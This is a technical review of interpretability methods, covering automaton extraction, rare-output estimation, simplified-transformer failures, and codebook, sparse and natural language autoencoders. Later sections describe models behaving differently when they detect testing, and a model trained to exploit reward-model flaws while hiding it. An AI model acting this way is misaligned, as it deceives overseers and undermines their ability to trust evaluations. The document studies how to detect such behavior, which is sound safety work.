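Weiss and colleagues point out that their automaton may still differ from the network even when it agrees with the cells. Random sampling can give a statistical guarantee, but only for inputs drawn the same way. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, examined whether an exact check is possible.

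One study compared recurrent language models that assign a weight to every string with automata that do the same. Its main theorem covers networks that have one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and that use rational numbers of unlimited precision. No algorithm can decide, for every such network and every automaton, whether the two are equivalent.

The proof uses a network that simulates a Turing machine, an idealized general-purpose computer. Marzouk and de la Higuera arrange its weights to match those of a one-state automaton for as long as the simulated machine keeps running, and to differ if it ever halts. An algorithm that decided equivalence would also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible. No algorithm can compute a distance between such a network and an automaton either, because the distance would be zero exactly when the two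 were equivalent. Comparing the two only on strings below a set length still takes exponential time in the worst case.

Real recurrent networks have finite precision, so they are already finite automata and the impossibility result does not apply to them directly. But Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that it is still NP-hard to decide whether a network and a probabilistic automaton differ by more than a given amount on at least one string up to a given length. This holds even for a network whose numbers need only two bits, and they argue that it extends to LSTMs and GRUs.

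They also found that an algorithm can decide one case without limiting string length. Suppose each model's probabilities add up to 1, and the question is whether the models differ by more than *c* on any string. The algorithm checks strings until each model has assigned them a total probability of at least 1 − *c*. Each remaining string has a probability of at most *c* under both models, so the models cannot differ by more than *c* on it.

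This check excludes every string less likely than *c*, which is a serious gap for safety. Any single long text is unlikely. If each word in a 100-word text has a probability of one half, the whole text has a probability of about 10^−30. Two models could pass the check even if only one of them could ever produce that text.

### Transformers, programs and proofs

Query-based extraction needs only the network's answers and a space of internal states to divide, so researchers have also tried it on transformers. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) uses the activations just before unembedding, the step that turns a vector into scores for possible outputs. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) treats an encoder-only transformer, which reads the whole input at once, as a continuous-state automaton and applies L* to it.

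Both papers note that the transitions are artificial, because a transformer does not compute the chosen vector from the previous one. The first paper therefore treats the transformer as a map from sequences to states, and the second calls its transitions a "simulation". The chosen vector is also only part of a transformer's state, so two prompts can share the same vector but later lead to different outputs. Splitting the vector space cannot separate such prompts. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* says these attempts have had mixed success.

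*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a system that turns recurrent networks into short Python programs rather than automata. MIPS trains the smallest network it can find that solves a task perfectly on test data, and simplifies the network's weights. It then looks for clusters of internal states that represent bits or whole numbers, and for formulas that reproduce the transitions between them. In a network that adds binary numbers, for example, the internal states formed four clusters, which encoded the output bit and the carry bit.

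MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Some failures came from noise, when a few wrong entries in the transition table kept the system from finding a formula. Others came from networks that represented information with continuous quantities, such as those that report the most frequent number so far. Michaud and colleagues also formally verified that the extracted addition program is correct for all binary numbers, not only those in the test set. The proof covers only the program, and a separate argument would be needed to show that the network always does the same.

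In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) come closer to that argument. They trained small networks to carry out arithmetic and to simulate Turing machines by reading and writing symbols on an unlimited grid. To extract a controller, they linked internal states within a set distance of each other and treated each connected group as one state. If the transitions conflicted in a way that merging groups couldn't resolve, they halved the distance and started again. This keeps rare transitions that appear in the recorded runs, but leaves transitions that never appeared undefined.

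GPT-6 Astra generated, and the researchers verified, eight proofs that the extracted controllers implement the intended algorithms for inputs of any length. One controller, extracted from a network with only 4,335 parameters trained on 75 recorded runs, can simulate every Turing machine that works on binary strings.

Extending the proofs to the networks requires an assumption. For controllers extracted by distance, the assumption is that every future run of the network will fit the extracted graph. The graph stopped changing after 23 sampled runs, which supports the assumption but does not prove it.

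For a second type of network, whose internal states are probability distributions, Papazov and colleagues give a numerical condition. Let *μ* be the smallest lead that the correct action has over any other when the state is perfectly discrete. If the real state is never more than *ε* away from that ideal, and rounding changes each score by at most *ρ*, the network always chooses the correct action when

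*μ* > *ε* + 2*ρ*.

The bound *ε* must hold for all valid inputs and runs of any length, which they also assume and support with experiments.

Longer testing cannot fully replace such assumptions. Papazov and colleagues proved that no algorithm can take any two controllers of this general kind and return a length such that, if the controllers agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on every input. They also built faulty controllers for binary addition and multiplication that match the correct ones on every input up to the training lengths but stop too early on longer ones. The faulty adder needs only 14 states, compared with 11 for the correct one.

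### How large are the networks?

| Source | Network size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobsson and colleagues | 1,000 recurrent units | Matched the recorded data, but too large to read easily |
| Dong and colleagues | 512 units | 82% to over 95% fidelity, including on movie reviews |
| Weiss and colleagues | two layers, hidden size up to 500 | At least 99.9% accuracy on random 10-state languages at size 500 |
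| Merrill and Tsilivis | 100 units | Exact automata for six of seven Tomita languages |
| Michaud and colleagues | at most 81 units | Programs for 32 of 62 tasks |
| Papazov and colleagues | 15 units for the smallest universal controller | Proof that the extracted controller is correct |

The largest network in the table handled a vocabulary of 30 words, and its recurrent weights were random and stayed fixed during training. Some methods fail on large vocabularies even when the network is modest in size. Dong and colleagues ran the L* method on their movie-review networks, and it reached the 400-second limit on both sets, the smaller of which had a vocabulary of about 21,000 words. Gaperon-8B, the open language model described earlier, holds 131,072 numbers across its layers for every token it processes.

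## Does agreement on test inputs carry over to rare and unfamiliar ones?

An agreement rate describes only the inputs tested. Anyone who relies on the abstract model assumes that it will keep matching the network on far more inputs, and perhaps on different kinds of input. The number of inputs tested limits what the test can establish about more inputs of the same kind. For different kinds, the conclusion depends on how much the inputs have changed, and sometimes the test supports no conclusion.

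### How much harm can fit inside the disagreements?

Suppose a network produces harmful output on a share *p* of its inputs, and the abstract model disagrees with it on a share *e*. If *e* is at least as large as *p*, the disagreements can include every harmful case, so the abstract model may never produce a harmful output. If *e* is smaller, the abstract model must reproduce the harm on at least *p* − *e* of the inputs. With 99.9% agreement, it must reproduce at least nine-tenths of the cases of a harm that occurs once in 100 inputs, but it can miss every case of a harm that occurs once in 1,000. The two-cell toy network with majority labels was exactly at this limit.

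In practice, a tester has to estimate *e*. If the true disagreement rate is *e*, the chance that the two models agree on all of *n* independently drawn inputs is (1 − *e*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*, so a tester who finds no disagreements can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

| Matches, with no mismatch | 95% upper bound on *e* | Mismatches this allows in a billion uses |
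|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | one in a billion | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the real number of mismatches may be zero. Most mismatches may also be harmless. But the agreement rate doesn't show which ones are, so a tester who wants to use this method to rule out a rare harm that occurs once in every N ordinary uses needs about 3N samples.

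### What does "probably approximately correct" guarantee?

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed an algorithm that extracts an automaton with a guarantee that it is "probably approximately correct". This means that, with confidence of at least 1 − *δ*, the automaton disagrees with the network on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs drawn from some distribution *D*. The analyst chooses *ε* and *δ* in advance.

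Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the method in detail. It is a version of L*, the query-based learning algorithm described earlier, with a limit on the size of the automaton. In round *i*, the algorithm proposes an automaton and compares it with the network on

(1/*ε*)(*i* ln 2 − ln *δ*)

random strings. If there is no mismatch, it stops. The number of strings grows with each round because every test is another chance for a bad automaton to pass by luck. With this formula, the chance in round *i* is at most *δ*/2^*i*, and these chances add up to at most *δ*. For *ε* = 0.001 and *δ* = 0.05, the first round takes about 3,700 strings and the twentieth about 16,900. For a single test without the *i* term, the formula reduces to the 3/*n* rule.

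The guarantee therefore has the same limits as the rule. An *ε* of 0.001 still allows a million disagreements in a billion uses, and those may include every harmful case. The guarantee also holds only for the distribution that supplied the test strings. If the automaton reaches its size limit before it passes a test, Mayr and colleagues can still prove a bound on its error, but the bound gets weaker with every mismatch in the last test.

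The method is more useful when applied to a specific requirement. The algorithm then learns an automaton for the strings that the network accepts and the requirement forbids, instead of approximating the whole network. If this automaton accepts any string, the network certainly violates the requirement, and the algorithm can supply an example. If it accepts none, the probability of a violation under *D* is at most *ε*, with confidence 1 − *δ*.

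One of their networks classified log files from Hadoop, a system for storing data across many machines, as normal or abnormal. On 33,600 test samples, half of them abnormal, it never mistook an abnormal log for a normal one. By the 3/*n* rule, such mistakes should affect fewer than about 0.02% of abnormal logs of the kind tested. Yet the algorithm found that the network accepted as normal some logs containing message types that never occurred in normal training logs.

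Checking a requirement directly on the network can also avoid errors that the abstract model introduces. Some automata extracted from a network that imitated a car's cruise control appeared to violate a rule about braking. Mayr and colleagues generated two million sequences from each of these automata and found no violation by the network itself. For a network that recognized a pattern in DNA, they could not extract an automaton in reasonable time, but the direct check finished and found no violation.

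### Estimating rare outputs without waiting for them

Ordinary sampling is too slow for the rarest harms, since a tester would need about a billion runs to see one case of an event with a probability of 10^−9. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define a problem they call low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, over an exactly specified distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare to find by sampling.

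Their more accurate methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the event is common, then multiplies each result by the input's original probability divided by its new one. In the toy network, a tester could draw *h* only from the range 0.73 to 0.74. A tenth of the samples would be dangerous, and each would count for 1/100, because the new distribution is 100 times as dense in that range. This gives the correct estimate, 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. A tester who drew from 0.74 to 0.75 instead would estimate zero.

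Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of a rare output without searching for dangerous inputs. It fits a distribution to the network's activations or outputs and calculates the probability from the tail of that distribution. One version splits each final-layer activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part, turning *n* real samples into *n*² synthetic ones.

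Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling and activation extrapolation on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used each method to estimate the probabilities of particular next tokens, which ranged from 10^−9 to 10^−5. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model and computed the reference answers from about 4.3 billion runs. Importance sampling did best, and both methods beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation, though, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that causes the rare output. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

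In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found serious errors in both approaches on the same benchmark. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The method that recombines activations gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks the rare event into a series of more likely steps, each of which moves a set of activations closer to producing the target token. Its estimates were closer to the truth overall but varied more from token to token. When they penalized underestimates much more than overestimates, the recombination method scored best because it tended to overestimate.

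They traced some of their method's worst underestimates to inaccurate tails in the distribution they had fitted to the activations. An abstract model can fail in a similar way, by describing common internal states well but rare ones badly.

These experiments vary the input, but the model always picks its most likely token. Deployed language models usually choose tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmful answer once in thousands of tries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always picked the most likely token. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from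 0.3% to 17.9%. An abstract model could match every answer produced by picking the most likely tokens and still leave out nearly all of this behavior.

Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They add a vector to the model's activations that makes harmful answers more common, then reweight the results to correct for this. With this method, 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around 10^−4.

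Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by changing the model's weights instead. They tested more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10^−9, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the setting where estimates were easiest to check, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−7, counting the computation needed to train the altered model. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10^−7 were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, which is precise enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-billion event.

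*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that carries summary statistics of the activations, such as their mean and variance, from layer to layer instead of drawing samples. Its advantage over sampling grows as the probability being estimated falls, but the result concerns simple networks with random weights, not trained ones.

Jones and colleagues forecast how the risk grows with the number of prompts. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to elicit a behavior, and extrapolate from the ten highest values. Under their rule, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in prompts. If the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10^−4, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Repeating that reduction gives about 0.2% for the riskiest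 prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution.

These methods could help check an abstract model if the analyst defines the rare event as a disagreement between the abstract model and the network. Applying them to the abstract model alone would not help, because if merging cells has removed the dangerous behavior, the correct estimate of its probability in that model is zero.

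### How far can the inputs shift?

A simple bound covers moderate changes in the inputs. Suppose the two models disagree at rate *e* in testing, and no input is more than *W* times as likely in use as it was in testing. The disagreement rate is the total probability of the inputs on which the models disagree. Each of those probabilities grows by a factor of at most *W*, so the disagreement rate in use is at most *W* · *e*.

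In the toy network, unfamiliar inputs made the dangerous interval ten times as likely and disagreement rose tenfold, exactly reaching this bound. If all 10,000 test inputs match and the tester can show that *W* is at most 10, disagreement in use is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

For long texts, *W* can be enormous even when each token's probability changes only slightly. If each of 100 tokens becomes 10% more likely, the whole text becomes 1.1^100, or about 13,800, times as likely. Multiplying the 0.03% bound from 10,000 matches by this factor gives an upper bound of over 400% on the disagreement rate, which rules out nothing. Yang and colleagues face the same problem in importance sampling, where small differences at each token multiply into very uneven weights.

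No value of *W* is large enough if an input can appear in use but had no chance of appearing in the test. Suppose such inputs make up a share *s* of use, and *W* still holds for the rest. The bound becomes *W* · *e* + *s*. If 1% of inputs in use are new in this sense, they can add one percentage point of disagreement, however large the test was. An adversary can send only such inputs.

Testers can keep *W* finite by broadening the test distribution. Wu and Hilton suggest making it wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, even a very small one. They have in mind a model that checks whether it is being tested and behaves well only when it is. If the test distribution gives each input at least a millionth of its deployment probability, *W* is at most a million, and *e* must be below 10^−8 to keep disagreement in deployment below 1%. Ordinary sampling would need 300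 million matches to show that, which is one reason to want better estimation methods. Testers would also have to build a distribution that includes inputs nobody has thought of.

Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. So if a discretized network agrees with the original on one wording of a request, that is only weak evidence that the two will agree on another.

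### What happened to simplified transformers on new inputs

The bound describes the worst case. To measure what happens in practice, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*) simplified part of a transformer and tested the simplified model on unfamiliar inputs.

Their main experiments used sentences of correctly nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 such sentences and scored them on predicting closing brackets that came at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. There were three main kinds of test sentence:

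- sentences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, but with different bracket types
- sentences with new patterns, which they divided into short and long
- sentences with deeper nesting than in training, up to 20 levels

The original transformers were perfect on familiar patterns, nearly perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

The simplifications all concerned attention in the second layer. An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and draws most on the tokens whose keys match best. In these transformers, the first layer computed each position's nesting depth, and the second used it to find the most recent bracket still open.

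Friedman and colleagues tried three simplifications. K-means clustering replaces each key and query with the center of its cluster, so it is a discretization in the sense used here. Projection keeps only the few directions along which the keys and queries vary most. The result is still continuous, so evidence about projection is only indirectly relevant to cells, through methods that project before they cluster. One-hot attention makes the head attend only to the best-matching token. It discretizes the attention pattern and, unlike the other two, does not depend on any sample of data.

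| Simplification | Familiar patterns | New patterns | Deeper nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | Fairly close match to the original | Worse match | Worse match |
| Projection | Nearly 100% the same predictions with only four dimensions | Clearly worse match | Worse match |
| One-hot attention | Close match | Close match | Worse match, but slightly more accurate than the original |

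Clustering lost fine distinctions that the network needed. With 16 clusters, most clusters of queries corresponded to one nesting depth, but some were close to keys from depths two levels away. On short sentences with new patterns, the clustered and projected heads tended to attend too far back, by an even number of positions. They preserved whether the depth was odd or even but blurred the exact depth.

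The clustered and projected models usually did worse than the original on unfamiliar sentences, so an analyst who relied on them would underestimate what the network could do. That could hide a risk if the skill were dangerous. With one-hot attention, the analyst would overestimate the network's reliability on deep nesting. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but still made a mistake because it also attended to other brackets, and one-hot attention removes that source of error.

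A random sample from the training distribution would also have revealed the gap on new patterns, so the gap may not strictly be a failure on unfamiliar inputs. Friedman and colleagues tested fresh sentences from that distribution and got nearly the same results as on the long sentences with new patterns. Almost all of the fresh sentences had new patterns too, because so many patterns are possible. The apparent agreement came partly from an easy test, since the sentences with familiar patterns were unusually short, at most 30 tokens. Deeper nesting is different, because the training distribution never produces it and no finite *W* covers it.

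### Computer code and instructions

The second study used character-level models with four layers and four attention heads per layer. Friedman and colleagues trained them on Java functions with at most three levels of brackets, then tested them on more deeply nested Java and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one head at a time by projection and did not try clustering, so the study is not direct evidence about cells.

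When the original model was correct, the simplified model agreed with it more often on Java than on the other languages. The difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification. Deeper nesting in Java had no visible effect, perhaps because other features of real code also indicate which bracket comes next.

The gap was larger for closing brackets and words that had already appeared in the function than for spaces and Java keywords. One head mattered far more than the others for repeated words. When that head was reduced to 16 dimensions, the simplified model agreed with the original on 75% of these predictions in Java, and on as few as 61% in another language. The head seemed to copy earlier text, which depends on attending to exactly the right place. An average over all characters would mostly hide this failure.

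Agreement was also lower overall when the original model's prediction was wrong, although the gap between Java and the other languages was generally smaller in these cases. The lower agreement is a concern for safety work, which is largely about mistakes.

A third experiment, which did include clustering, tested models on turning instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands and gave milder results. When the test combined a familiar verb in new ways, neither clustering nor projection produced a visible gap. When the test required longer outputs than in training, both produced a small but consistent gap. So simplified models do not always fail on new kinds of input.

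### Why the simplified models diverged

Friedman and colleagues give two possible explanations. The first is that the data used to build the simplification did not contain the relevant cases. They computed the clusters and directions for the bracket models from 1,000 training sentences, none nested more than ten deep, so nothing in the sample showed how the network represents depth 11. Based on plots of the keys and queries, they expect that adding deeper sentences could reduce the gap. This would help only with unfamiliar inputs that the analyst can anticipate.

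The other explanation is that some features matter for unfamiliar inputs but account for little of the variation between internal states. Clustering and projection preserve large differences better than small ones, so they can lose these features even when the data contain them, and more data would not necessarily help. How strongly a network represents a feature depends partly on how common it was in training and how hard it is to compute. A rare dangerous behavior could easily depend on a weakly represented feature.

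Neither explanation applies to one-hot attention, which doesn't use the data. It does better on deep nesting because the ideal solution to the bracket task attends to a single bracket, and one-hot attention forces the model to do this. On a task that requires combining information from several tokens, the same simplification could make the model worse.

Friedman and colleagues tested small transformers on narrow tasks and leave large language models to future work. They also simplified only one component at a time, and warn that simplifying a whole circuit at once might cause larger errors on unfamiliar inputs.

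## What is lost when language-model activations are turned into codes, sparse features or text?

Researchers have replaced activations with codes, sparse features or text in language models larger than those Friedman and colleagues tested. Each replacement keeps some of the information in an activation and discards the rest, but only codes are a discretization in the strict sense.

| Method | What replaces the activation | How discrete it is |
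|---|---|---|
| Codebook features | The sum of a few vectors from a fixed list | Fully, because only finitely many sums exist |
| Sparse autoencoder | A sum of a few learned directions, each with its own strength | Only if the analyst ignores the strengths and records which directions are on |
| Natural language autoencoder | A written description of up to about 500 tokens | The text is discrete, but one activation can produce many different texts |

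### Codebook features

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) gave each attention head its own codebook, a learned list of vectors called codes. Some models also had a codebook for each feedforward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The codebook replaces each activation with the sum of the *k* codes closest to it in direction. With *k* = 1 and 10,000 codes, the component has only 10,000 possible outputs, and each code defines one cell, the set of activations it replaces.

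Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network to work with its codebooks. Performance was much worse when they kept the network's weights fixed, so the codes describe the retrained network better than the original.

The method was tested on a machine with 100 states, each of which leads to ten others with equal probability. A four-layer transformer learned to predict the machine's output, in which each state appears as a two-digit number. A transition is valid if the machine can make it.

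| Codebooks | Possible outputs per component | Next-digit accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | continuous | 46.4% | 96.8% |
| Attention only, 1 code of 2,000 | 2,000 | 46.3% | 96.4% |
| Attention and feedforward, 1 code of 10,000 | 10,000 | 45.3% | 63.7% |
| Attention and feedforward, 4 codes of 2,000 | about 7 × 10^11 | 46.0% | 76.3% |
| Attention and feedforward, 16 codes of 20,000 | about 3 × 10^55 | 46.3% | 91.5% |
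| Attention and feedforward, 128 codes of 20,000 | about 10^335 | 46.4% | 95.8% |

With one code for every component, accuracy fell by about one percentage point, but invalid transitions rose from 3% to 36%. Accuracy measures only whether the top-ranked digit was right, and even the original network was wrong more than half the time because the machine picks its next state at random. A network can keep the same top-ranked digits while giving more probability to digits the machine would never produce.

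Adding codes recovered most of the valid transitions but gave each component far too many possible outputs to list. Tamkin and colleagues interpreted the model with 63.7% valid transitions. Its codes identified the machine's states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. So codes can be easy to interpret even in a network that has lost much of the original behavior.

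They also added codebooks to the attention heads of a language model with 410 million parameters. With eight codes per head, next-token accuracy on Wikipedia text fell from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the level of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. This average doesn't show which tokens the model no longer predicts correctly.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) describes a codebook that gave the word "entertainment" one code in a negative movie review and another in a positive one. Of the tokens with the first code, 91% had the negative label, so an analyst who called the code "negative" would be wrong about the other 9%. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) describes a method that converts reasoning traces into discrete tokens and discards the continuous version after training. An analyst can then read the tokens the model reasons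 with, but the layers that process them still have continuous activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation *h* as

*ĥ* = *b* + *z*_1 *d*_1 + *z*_2 *d*_2 + …

Here *b* is a fixed vector, each *d* is a learned direction called a feature, and each *z* is that feature's strength. An encoder computes the strengths from the activation and sets all but a few to zero. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as the Byzantine Empire. The strengths are continuous, so the autoencoder does not sort activations into cells. But an analyst who records only which features are active puts every activation with the same active features into one cell.

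In a common design called TopK, the encoder keeps the *k* highest-scoring features and drops the rest. A feature can therefore turn off just because other features outrank it. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, a small language model, and measured how often a feature that was on for one text stayed on for a paraphrase. Rare features stayed on 64.5% of the time with *k* = 32, but 49.7% with *k* = 128. Over the same range, reconstruction error in the widest autoencoders fell from 1.35 to 0.89.

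When the text was paraphrased, features closest to the cutoff turned off in 94% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. Some of these changes may be correct, because a feature may represent wording that the paraphrase altered. A training method that targeted the problem raised the figure for rare features by about nine percentage points, but "rare" meant active on 0.5% to 5% of activations. Huang and colleagues left rarer features out of the averages because they had too few examples, so the results provide little evidence about a feature that appears once in a million tokens.

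### Why squared error neglects rare and weak directions

Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by variance explained:

1 − (average squared distance from *h* to *ĥ*) / (average squared distance from *h* to the mean activation).

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean.

Suppose a feature appears in a fraction *p* of activations, with strength *a* along a direction that no other feature uses. Leaving it out adds *p* · *a*² to the average squared error. If *a*² equals the total variance and the feature appears once in 10,000 activations, this increase is 0.01% of the variance. If the feature is also ten times weaker, the increase is 0.0001%. An autoencoder with a limited number of features therefore reduces its error more by representing common, strong directions than rare, weak ones.

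Squared error also doesn't measure how later layers use a direction. A later layer may multiply a weak signal by a large weight, so losing the signal could change the output completely. This matters because some safety-related directions carry little of the activations' energy, as the quantization studies in the next section found.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, showed how misleading a high score can be. In the ten language models they studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction, mainly because of a few extremely large values. The autoencoders reproduced this direction almost perfectly. If it holds a share *w* of the variance, then

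unexplained share of all variance ≈ (1 − *w*) × unexplained share of the rest.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Training them on activations with that direction removed reduced this error by about a third. In the other models tested, this reduced the error by less than 5%.

The dominant direction also affects which features analysts study. Analysts often rank features by how much removing each one harms the model's predictions. When Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, at least 43 of the top 50 features, on average, had no match in five of the models. Most of these features were arbitrary pieces of the dominant direction.

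### Rare concepts and plain probes

Some concepts are too rare for an autoencoder to learn. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example from bird photographs. So few birds had purple underparts that the autoencoder learned no feature for them, and none of the four images retrieved for the concept showed it.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and found that the training data and assumptions about feature frequency strongly affect what an autoencoder recovers. In an artificial dataset with known features, one method recovered 100% of the features when its settings covered their true frequencies, but 3.9% when the settings did not. Training on text from a specialized domain can improve coverage of rare concepts, but the analyst has to know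 which domain to choose.

Even when the autoencoder has a feature for a concept, that feature may be inactive while the concept is present. Sometimes a more specialized feature activates instead, which researchers call absorption. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as proof that the information is absent.

Autoencoders can also split continuous concepts, such as temperature or age, into pieces. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that language models often arrange such concepts along curves or surfaces. Different features respond to different, partly overlapping parts of the curve or surface. Together the features can still reconstruct the activations well, but an analyst who looks at them one at a time may not notice that they represent the same concept.

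For detecting known concepts, a probe (a simple classifier trained directly on activations, using labeled examples) often works at least as well as sparse features. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers based on sparse features did not outperform probes, even with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because the features contain less information than the original activation.

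Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are still useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for. A probe needs labels, which an analyst cannot provide for an unknown danger. An autoencoder can suggest candidate concepts without labels, but only if it has learned a relevant feature, and it is most likely to lack features for the rarest concepts.

### Natural language autoencoders

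In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn an activation into text and then back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built each NLA from two copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token and generates a description. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from that description alone.

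They first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was enough to explain 30% to 40% of the variance. The main training then repeated four steps:

1. Run the original model on text, record an activation at one layer and scale it to length one.
2. Have the verbalizer generate descriptions of it.
3. Have the reconstructor predict the activation from each description, and measure the squared error.
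4. Use reinforcement learning to make descriptions with small errors more likely, and adjust the reconstructor to reduce its own error.

A penalty kept the verbalizer close to its starting point, and the resulting NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance. The score doesn't measure whether the text is readable or true. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

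Although the descriptions omit 20% to 40% of the variance, they have revealed safety-relevant information that the model's output did not. Anthropic used NLAs to look for signs that a model is treating a situation as a test (evaluation awareness). For each response from Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens and counted the response as aware if any description indicated a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, no response mentioned being tested.

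Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports measured rates of evaluation awareness of 16% on a test of destructive coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was under 1% on real conversations from claude.ai. Nobody can observe the true rate, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure responded as expected. It rose when they added a vector associated with testing to the activations and fell when they subtracted it. More realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged. These results are good evidence that the measure tracks evaluation awareness, but they don't show that the percentages are accurate.

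Sampling can also miss brief signals. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token in a long transcript takes too much compute, and only a sample is described. If the signal appears in 1% of a response's tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss it 61% of the time. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, NLAs detected awareness less often than the model openly stated it, apparently because the statements made up only a small part of long responses.

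NLAs also helped an AI auditor identify a motive planted in a model. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor with an NLA but no access to the training data identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

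Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the underlying motive. The sparse autoencoders and the NLA were both trained only on generic text, but the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so some of what it revealed may have come from its own weights rather than the activation. Descriptions from NLAs trained at a later layer included specific habits but not the reward-model motive, so a description of one layer can omit what a description of another would reveal.

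Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that NLAs can also reveal information a model doesn't report when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blog author's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the original text. With longer NLA training, however, some audit scores fell while reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions may drop information that helps an auditor but adds little to reconstruction.

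### When a description is useful but false

NLA descriptions contain many false details, which researchers call confabulations. A description might correctly say that a text is about a Korean dynasty but include a made-up king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims that recurred across neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

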